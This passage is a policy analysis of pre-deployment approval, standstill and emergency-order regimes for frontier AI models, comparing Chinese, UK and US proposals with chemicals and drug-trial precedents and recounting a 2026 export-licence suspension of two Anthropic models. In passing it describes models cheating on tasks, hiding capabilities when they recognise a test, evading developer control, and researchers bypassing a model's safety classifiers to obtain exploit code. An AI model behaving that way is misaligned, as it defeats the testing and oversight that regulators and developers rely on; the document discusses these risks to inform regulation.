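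These are definite pass marks, which S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act lack. They suit a regulator concerned mainly with political and other unlawful content, because one bad answer in ten may cause embarrassment but is unlikely to cause deaths. The same failure rate would be disastrous if the bad answers helped with biological weapons.

The regulator regularly publishes counts of the services that have completed the process. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the total for 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total for 2025. The latest count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November.

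| Date | Services filed nationally, running total | Applications registered locally, running total |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

National filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 66 a month in September and October 2026. If each review takes three to six months, officials have about 200 to 400 filings under review at any time. A state can therefore review services before launch on a large scale, at least when the tests are as standardised as these. The counts cover only services that got through, so they don't measure how often officials refuse a service or how many providers give up.

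Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes two of them. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that lawyers have observed many firms now registering their assessments with local offices instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators in practice began to treat registration more like licensing. Both could be right, since Zhang describes what firms formally have to do and Sheehan describes how officials behave. Chinese law has a separate word for a permit and does not use it here.

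In practice, the filing works as a licence for a public chatbot service. Officials examine the file, can send it back, and issue a number at the end, and a live service must display the name and number of the model it uses. In September 2025 the regulator publicised ten enforcement cases. One concerned the duty to assess the safety of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter media, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*. The filing is not a licence to train a model, and its tests provide little evidence about catastrophic risk.

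### The proposal in the UK

The UK does not require developers to get approval before deploying frontier models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in September 2026 that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a release they consider unacceptable (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). Developers work with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, voluntarily.

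In November *Guardrails for Growth*, a report by the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, called for a law to change this. According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee wants mandatory safety assessments, with independent scrutiny, before anyone deploys a high-risk system. A new regulator, separate from the institute, could "delay or prohibit deployment", pause risky training or testing, and suspend services already running. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a fresh assessment.

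The committee would also divide the work, with ministers deciding how much risk the country should accept, the institute supplying the technical evidence, and the regulator enforcing the result. This is better than leaving one official to weigh benefits against risks, because a technical body has no special authority to decide how many lives a new medicine is worth. It would also spare the institute a job it has declined. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that in 2024 the institute said it would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

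However, a regulator can have the power to prohibit deployment without developers needing its prior approval. The committee's proposal, as SCL summarises it, leaves open whether a developer may deploy or must keep waiting if it has submitted its assessment and the independent reviewers have finished, but the regulator has not acted. The bill's drafters will have to decide which rule applies.

The government has not taken up the proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by 10 Downing Street at the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for an international agreement on human control of AI and offers companies the institute's help with evaluation. He asks the companies to be transparent, so the arrangement remains voluntary. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) had already noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government elected in 2024 had promised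 to regulate frontier development but had not done so.

### What happened when US chemicals law changed its default

No country has moved frontier AI from a system where companies may deploy unless the regulator objects to one where they must wait for approval. The US has made that change for new chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a new substance. Until 2016, the company could start once the review period ended, unless the EPA had acted to stop or restrict it.

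The old default gave companies little reason to test. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. Companies had by then submitted some 32,000 new chemicals for review, and the Environmental Protection Agency had taken some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500. The agency could demand tests only after showing that a substance might be dangerous or that people would be widely exposed to it, which is hard to show without test data.

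In June 2016 Congress amended the Act. The agency must now make a finding on every new substance before a company may manufacture it. If the agency finds that the substance is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If it finds that it has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that restricts or forbids manufacture in the meantime. The agency still has 90 days to decide, which can be extended to 180. If it misses the deadline, the company gets its fee back but still cannot start manufacturing.

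Congress applied the new rule immediately, even to notices already under review. The number of pending cases rose from its usual level of about 300 to more than 600 by early 2017. The agency announced in August 2017 that it had cleared the excess, but reviews remained slow. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that since 2017 the agency had typically completed fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days, and partly blamed poor workforce planning. In May 2025 the agency counted about 500 new chemicals whose reviews were overdue.

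The comparison with the years before 2016 makes the old system look better than it was. Reviews then ended automatically after 90 days, so the agency could appear punctual even if it had hardly read the files. The figures also measure only delay. There is no matching count of the injuries that the longer reviews prevented, so nobody can say whether the benefits of the change outweighed its drawbacks.

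A queue can also affect the quality of decisions. When every product must wait for approval, companies and their own superiors put pressure on reviewers, and softening a finding is easier than hiring more toxicologists. In 2024 the agency's inspector general concluded that managers had retaliated against three scientists who disagreed with them over new-chemical assessments.

The most useful lesson for AI is that treating missing data as a ground for an order gives companies a reason to supply it. The new chemicals law does this, whereas under the old one missing data favoured the company. The other lesson comes from Congress changing the default overnight without first making sure that the agency had enough reviewers.

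### The argument for prior approval

The case for making frontier models wait rests on four premises:

1. A deployed model can do harm that nobody can undo.
2. The developer knows more about the model than the government does.
3. Tests before deployment can detect the danger.
4. A regulator can judge the results.

If all four are true, it makes sense to require a yes before deployment. They are not equally secure.

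The premise that harm may be irreversible is the easiest to defend, since nobody can recall published weights. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. The objection is that most deployments can be reversed, because a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it within minutes, although it cannot take back a recipe that someone has already copied. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance if criminals attack a hospital while a better defensive tool awaits approval. The premise therefore supports requiring approval for releasing weights, and for models near a few extreme capabilities, much more than for every hosted model. However, a national regulator can do nothing about weights that a foreign company publishes.

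Developers also clearly know more about their models than officials do. They hold the weights, the training records and the results of failed experiments. They told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its own model meets it. An opponent of licensing can accept all this and conclude only that the government should demand information, as S. 2938 would. The chemicals record is evidence against that view, because companies supplied little data when they benefited from withholding it. S. 2938 would address this with very large fines. However, fines work only if officials know what to ask for, whereas an applicant for approval has to work out for itself what would convince them. A harder objection to answer is that developers are often surprised by their own models too, and no rule can make them disclose information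 that nobody has.

The value of approval before deployment depends mainly on whether tests can detect dangerous models. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers submit 200 models, of which ten are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The regulator then stops eight dangerous models and 19 safe ones. It approves 173, of which two are dangerous, so the share of dangerous models among those released falls from 5% to about 1.2%. Many people would accept 19 unnecessary delays for that reduction.

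Now suppose the test catches only 20% of the dangerous models. The regulator still holds up 19 safe models, but it stops only two dangerous ones and approves the other eight, which make up about 4.5% of all approved models. An approved model is then nearly as likely to be dangerous as an untested one, and the government's approval may make people less careful.

There are reasons to worry about the lower figure. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes research by the AI Security Institute on "cheating", in which a model pursues a task by means that its instructions rule out. The institute suggests that as models become more capable, their cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test would defeat the purpose of testing before release. S. 2938 includes this possibility in its definition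 of "scheming behavior", which covers a system that hides its true capabilities, and would have the department collect data on how likely such behaviour is. It is sensible to collect this data before setting an approval rule, because the rule should be based on an estimate of how many dangerous models the tests miss. The tests are probably good enough already for some dangers; for example, if a model readily explains how to make a nerve agent, a chemist can find that out by asking it.

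Prior approval also depends on the regulator. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment. Even a well-staffed regulator has an incentive to keep asking for more tests, because the public will blame it if a model it approved causes a disaster but will rarely notice the benefits of a model it held back. Officials who can stop a product by doing nothing can also use that power to reward political allies.

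There are few frontier models, however. Belfield counted between five and ten leading companies in 2024 and expected each to train a frontier model only once or twice a year. That would mean five to 20 reviews a year, whereas the EPA normally has about 300 chemicals pending at once. A regulator could then give each model months of expert attention. There would be far more reviews if every update to a model needed its own approval.

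## Deployment unless the regulator objects

Under notice and objection, the developer notifies the regulator of a model and may deploy it unless the regulator objects. The developer therefore benefits when the regulator does not respond. For example, a developer that gave notice in March and had heard nothing by September could have had paying users for months.

Rules of this kind differ in whether the developer has to wait. Some impose a standstill, a fixed period after notice when the developer may not deploy. If the period ends without an objection, the law treats the regulator as having agreed, which lawyers call deemed approval. US chemicals law worked this way until 2016. Other rules require notice but no standstill, so the developer can file and deploy on the same day, and any objection amounts to a recall. The loosest rules let developers deploy without notifying the regulator, which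 has only an emergency power to suspend or restrict a dangerous model. The regulator may then know nothing about the model when a problem arises, unless some other rule requires the developer to report on it.

A standstill is useful only if officials can read the file in time. If they can't, they may allow a deployment without having read the file, or object simply to gain time.

### The 30-day rule for drug trials

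The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long used a standstill period for trials of new drugs. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its animal studies, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. It may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The company needs an ethics committee's approval, but it does not need the FDA's explicit approval.

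The FDA can put a first trial on hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the researchers are not qualified, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The last ground gives companies a reason to send enough data. The 2016 chemicals reform created the same incentive, but it also made every company wait for a decision.

FDA officials normally try to settle a problem with the company before they put a trial on hold, unless volunteers are in immediate and serious danger. The FDA is supposed to reply within 30 days to a company that has dealt with its objections, but the trial cannot resume until the agency lifts the hold, even if the reply is late. The FDA can also halt a trial that has been running for a year, so deemed approval does not end its power to object.

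The 30-day rule is a poor precedent for the public launch of a frontier model, which can reach millions of people in its first week. A first drug trial usually involves between 20 and 80 people, and doctors watch them closely. US law lets that trial go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator objects, but requires prior approval before the drug goes on general sale. For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent to a first trial would be a release to a few hundred vetted users after 30 days' notice.

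### The 2024 bill

The US bill that came closest to this approach for AI was the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024). It lapsed when Congress's term ended in January 2025, two weeks after Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an Under Secretary, and authorised $50 million for it. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. It would have overseen models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It could not have required developers to test whether a model might escape their control unless the tests related to those risks.

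The procedure had six steps:

1. The developer tests its model with an evaluation that the office has designed. The evaluation compares the model's help with what a person could do without access to any model of this class.
2. The developer notifies the office in writing and sends it the results.
3. The office may open a review, but does not have to.
4. If it opens one, it has 90 days from accepting the notice to judge whether the developer's safeguards are sufficient. It can demand more material.
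5. Within five days of finishing, it tells the developer the result. It may prohibit deployment, in which case it must explain why and give technical feedback.
6. The developer may ask for a second review, which takes up to 90 days and has priority over other work. It may also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90 days.

A developer that lost, asked for a second review at once, lost again and then appealed could have waited 280 days for a final answer. The first period starts when the office accepts the notice, and the bill does not say how quickly it must do so. An overworked office could have gained time by treating notices as incomplete.

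### Did the 2024 bill make developers wait?

The bill does not expressly forbid deployment during a review. Its penalty clause bans only deployment of a model that "has been prohibited from deployment". A developer could have run the evaluation on Monday, sent the notice on Tuesday and released the model on Wednesday, having done everything the bill expressly required before release.

The bill contains some signs that its sponsors wanted a standstill. It calls the procedure "Pre-Deployment review" and places the duties on a person "seeking to deploy" a model. The power to prohibit deployment would also achieve little if the developer could publish the weights a day earlier. A judge might take this into account, but would be reluctant to punish a company for breaking a ban that Congress did not write into the law.

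The Secretary of Commerce could probably have closed the gap by regulation. The bill let the Secretary set timelines for testing and notice, so a rule could have required notice at least 95 days before release. Breaking the rule would have brought a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the bill made such rules optional, and a later Secretary could have repealed them, so it would have been safer to close the gap by adding a sentence to the bill itself.

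Other gaps are harder to explain. The office could open a first review only after receiving a notice, so it could not have reviewed or prohibited a model whose developer never sent one. That developer would have faced the daily fine and perhaps a court order to comply, but not the bill's prison sentence of up to ten years, which applied only to someone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model.

Deemed approval would also have been permanent, unlike in drug trials. The office would have lost its power over a model after about 95 days, so it could not have reopened the case if users discovered in the sixth month that the model could design a pathogen.

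The definition also required a covered model to be "accessible to users in the United States". Taken literally, this excluded any model that nobody outside the company could use yet, although the whole procedure was meant to happen before release. A court would surely have rejected that reading.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as filed in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, sets no mandatory waiting period before deployment. The Secretary of Commerce could intervene only by finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power extends to development and internal use, so the Secretary could act against a prototype that the developer had never released.

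The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also arise from the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

"Imminent" is harder to interpret. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present for years before anyone comes to harm. On a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend a model as soon as it creates a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, even if disaster is unlikely to happen soon. A court might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning and require evidence that harm is close. The sponsors should clarify the definition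 in the bill, because it determines how early the Secretary can act.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger leaves no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give the developer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

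Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to apply for a hearing. If it applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If the developer applies on 2 March instead, the Secretary must decide by 1 April, and the provisional order lapses by 8 April.

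These deadlines protect the developer from delay by officials. If the Secretary does not decide the hearing in time, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and the provisional order still lapses on 15 April. The developer can then deploy the model, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

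An emergency order could apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while a named safeguard is missing, instead of shutting a model down completely. For instance, the Secretary could suspend a model's answers on virology until the developer installs a working filter. An order limited in this way is close to a licence condition, except that it expires.

#### Proof and court review

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting, where agencies use the same standard to suspend a supplier, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a low standard, and an officer the Secretary has chosen may conduct the hearing. But the developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on.

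No court could review a provisional order before a final order replaced it, unless the developer claimed that section 8 or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A model could therefore be off the market for more than six weeks without any judge considering whether the facts justified the order. If courts treat a model's outputs as speech, the lack of prompt review would be open to challenge under the First Amendment.

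A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would normally stay in force during the case. The bill would require the court to move as fast as it can and to set a schedule within ten days.

Breaking an emergency order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, ten times the bill's usual maximum, and each day would count as a separate violation. Anyone who broke an order wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

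The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not evade the order by renaming the model. But someone who had already downloaded published weights would not be bound unless they were working with the developer.

#### How the Secretary would find out

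The Secretary can use an emergency power only if someone notices the emergency. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. But only very large developers need a verifier. For other developers, the Secretary would rely on incident reports, the developers' own publications and whatever the government's experts discovered.

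The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the House, has a narrower trigger. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that companies would notify the Department of Homeland Security of serious incidents within 15 days, and that the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. But an incident counts only if it occurs outside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. July's break-in at Hugging Face might have met neither condition. The department would then have had no power to respond, a gap that Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not have.

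### Anthropic's draft and the role of judges

Anthropic has proposed that the government should need a judge's approval to stop a model. In October 2026 Reuters, citing Politico, reported that the company's representatives had privately shown lawmakers a draft bill. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend a model, but could not suspend one itself. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

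The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the list of dangers is shorter. According to Reuters, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent or a nuclear weapon would seem to fall outside that list.

| | 2024 Senate bill | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
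|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Lapsed | Pending in the House | Private draft |
| Who can stop a model | Under Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| When | Within about 95 days of notice | At any time | After Commerce has identified a risk |
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | The same kinds of weapon, plus autonomous attacks or crimes and loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
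| How long the stop lasts | No end date | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Not reported |

Going to a judge first need not be slow, since federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. The greater difficulty is that Commerce would have to persuade a judge with no technical training that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, when much of the evidence might be on the developer's servers. If the evidence was unclear at the start, Anthropic's draft would probably leave the model running. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary to restrict or stop it anyway and gather a fuller case during the next 45 days.

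Anthropic would benefit from this arrangement, since the draft would regulate the company and the government restricted two of its models in June. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", though that is true only if the judge agrees. Involving a judge from the start would make the power much easier to defend under the First Amendment, and harder for an administration to use against a company it disliked. Baker Botts describes the text as an early draft, so its standard of proof may still change.

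### Where the bills stand

According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September that the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. No news of a hearing had appeared by the start of December, and Trahan was still reworking the bill. In January, Democrats will take control of the committee that holds the bill. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, names Frank Pallone as the committee's likely chair.

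The July text would stop states from requiring approval on catastrophic-risk grounds before release. Trahan's outline of 19 November would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast. Depending on the final wording, a state might then be able to make developers wait by imposing its own standstill.

### Too late, or too easily abused?

Critics argue that emergency powers can be used only when it is too late. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that under the FRONTIER Act the government would learn of many incidents that have harmed no one, including any loss of control of a model, but could act only on large ones. The Secretary could not suspend a model that had escaped from its test environment without also finding an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts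 notes that none of the incidents that leading laboratories had disclosed by early November had come near those figures.

The objection is most persuasive for published weights, which no order can recall, and less so for a model on the developer's own servers. It also depends on what "imminent" means. If a present risk of future disaster counts as imminent, the Secretary could act on a bad test result before anyone was hurt.

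Some people who want more oversight support emergency powers. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The Alliance for a Better Future praises the FRONTIER Act for its "meaningful emergency response authority" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements compiled by Rep. Trahan's office. The office is promoting its own bill, so it would naturally pick the most favorable comments, and several of the groups it quotes also ask for changes.

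The reply to the critics is that an official who can stop a model without showing an emergency may do so for bad reasons, such as punishing a company for its politics or protecting a competitor. The controls of June 2026 made this worry more concrete. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls them "questionable" and suggests that the White House's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI". Section 8 partly addresses this concern by allowing federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through that section. A developer could sue over any other restriction on that ground. But an administration might still avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government.

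The risk of arbitrary use comes from officials' discretion, and a standstill before deployment need not give them much. A rule that every developer must wait 30 days after submitting specified test results treats all developers alike. Officials exercise discretion when they decide whether to object, and a statute can limit this by setting narrow grounds for objection, requiring written reasons and providing quick access to a court. Fear of abuse is therefore a better reason to oppose a vague power to object than to oppose a short standstill.

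### Choosing a default for a model nobody has reviewed

Comparing the harm from release with the loss from delay helps to show when waiting is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an unreviewed model is dangerous, *H* the harm a dangerous model would do if released, and *D* the loss from delaying a safe one. Assume for now that a review always finds the danger.

Releasing the model at once has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Waiting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*, because the delay is wasted only if the model was safe. Release is therefore cheaper when *p* × *H* is less than (1 − *p*) × *D*. Dividing both sides by *H* and by (1 − *p*) gives the rule:

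*p* / (1 − *p*) < *D* / *H*

The left side is the odds that the model is dangerous. The right side is the loss from delay relative to the harm. All figures in these two cases are illustrative.

| | Hosted model with modest capabilities | Published weights of a model strong in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger, *p* | 2% | 1% |
| Harm, *H* | $500 million | $100 billion |
| Cost of a 30-day delay, *D* | $50 million | $200 million |
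| *p* / (1 − *p*) | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| *D* / *H* | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| Expected cost of release | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Expected cost of waiting | $49 million | $198 million |
| Cheaper choice | Release | Wait |

The biology model is less likely to be dangerous than the hosted one, but its release should wait because it could do much more harm. Immediate release would have a lower expected loss than waiting only if the model's chance of being dangerous were below about 1 in 500.

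Whether a standstill is worthwhile also depends on its length. If each month costs $200 million, a six-month wait for the biology model costs $1.2 billion when the model is safe, or about $1.19 billion in expectation, which is more than the $1 billion expected cost of release. On these figures, a 30-day standstill is worthwhile, but a six-month one is not unless the longer review finds dangers that the shorter one would miss.

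The least realistic part of the formula is its assumption of a perfect review. If reviewers catch only a share *s* of dangerous models, waiting prevents only that share of the harm, and the right side of the rule becomes *D* / (*s* × *H*). If they catch one in five, the 30-day wait for the biology model prevents $200 million of expected harm at an expected cost of $198 million. The benefit of waiting then barely exceeds its cost, even though the model is no less dangerous.

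The formula also treats *H* as fixed, but the government's later powers can change it. If the Secretary can suspend a hosted model on its third day, the harm may be a small fraction of what it would otherwise have been. An emergency power therefore makes early release safer for hosted models, but does little for published weights. Waiting may also prevent less harm than the formula implies if a foreign company is about to publish a similar model, since much of the harm would happen anyway.

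Another omission is who bears each loss. The developer loses revenue during a delay, while other people would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model. A developer that compared only its own losses would release too early, even if it used the right value of *p*. A delay also harms users, such as patients who would have benefited from a model's medical research, so *D* should include more than the developer's lost sales.

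Expected values also give a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths the same weight as 100 certain deaths. Many people would pay more to avoid the 1% chance, particularly if society could not easily recover from 10,000 deaths. They could give *H* a higher value to reflect this, but the formula does not determine how much higher.

*p* is the hardest number to estimate, and for a model nobody has reviewed, any estimate is little more than a guess. That is a good reason to require test results with the notice, as the 2024 bill did. Officials could use a 30-day standstill to decide which few models need a longer review and let the rest go ahead. The statute would have to let them extend the standstill for those few and suspend the others later if the initial review turned out to be wrong.

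## The June 2026 US licence requirement for two Anthropic models

The US government has once required a frontier developer to hold a licence for its models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. The department acted under export law because no AI statute gave it the power to stop a deployment. It withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

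### Launch and shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public version, Fable 5, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

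Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Fortune (2026) cites reports that the White House allowed 90 minutes to comply. Both accounts could be true, since a company that asks for evidence when it has only 90 minutes to comply can easily seem to be refusing.

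Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night.

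### An export licence for a named product

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control exports of civilian technology that has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security often does this by adding a type of product to a published list. To move faster, it can privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a named product now needs a licence. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

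Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. He invoked that risk in the letter but, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

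The requirement was also much wider than the risk. It covered every foreign person anywhere, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented on these grounds. A worldwide rule could still make sense if hostile users might reach a model through a third country. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

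Under the "deemed export" rule in export law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US is exporting it to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in Seattle counts as an export to Canada, unless she is a US citizen or permanent resident.

It is much less clear that the engineer receives any technology when she asks a chatbot a question. There are three candidates for what Anthropic might be exporting:

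- **The weights.** These fit the rule best, but they stay on the servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff.
- **The answers.** Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs could count as technology, because the regulations include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not single out any kind of answer.
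- **Access to the running model.** The letter seems to rely on this theory, although the bureau published three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treat remote use of software as something other than an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the power was missing.

The government's best reply is that access to a model leaks some of what makes it valuable, because of distillation, in which someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review points out that engineers can also, with much effort, work backwards from a program's object code to its source code, and the regulations still do not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the US as a deemed export.

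Commerce would probably have struggled to defend the access theory in court. After *Loper Bright* it could not count on judicial deference, especially for a reading that departed from the bureau's earlier opinions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which left little for a judge to block.

### Why everyone lost access

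The letter allowed Anthropic to serve US citizens and permanent residents inside the country, but Anthropic shut them out because it could not reliably distinguish them from other users. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows who pays, but neither proves citizenship or permanent residence.

Foreign users were even harder to identify among business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that companies build models into internal tools and automated systems, so a foreign employee may use a model without logging in. Anthropic would have had to rely on each customer to identify its own foreign employees, and it risked penalties for any mistakes. The letter took effect at once, so Anthropic had no time to build a screening system. It could apply for a licence through the bureau's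 online portal, but an application would not have restored service that night.

The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

A licence condition that applies only to some users will affect others too unless the developer can tell which users it covers. The regulator could give the developer a few weeks to set up identity checks, or accept reasonable checks as enough. Otherwise, a cautious developer will block everyone, which has the effect of a worldwide recall even if the regulator did not intend one.

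### The partial release and the lifting

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Semafor, the list covers more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

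Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

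Not all former users of Mythos 5 regained access at once. Although export law no longer required Anthropic to ask for permission, the company wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

### Three undertakings without a licence

In his letter of 30 June, which The Indian Express (2026) quotes, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

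1. "proactively detect and address" security risks associated with the models;
2. work "diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
3. tell the government about any malicious activity.

He reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

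The three promises were not licence conditions, although they resemble them, because there was no licence. Lutnick's two later letters each declared that Anthropic did not need one, first for some users of Mythos 5 and then for everyone. If Commerce had issued a licence on the same terms, breaking one of them would have violated the export regulations and could have led to a penalty. After Commerce dropped the requirement, Anthropic could break all three promises without making an unlawful export.

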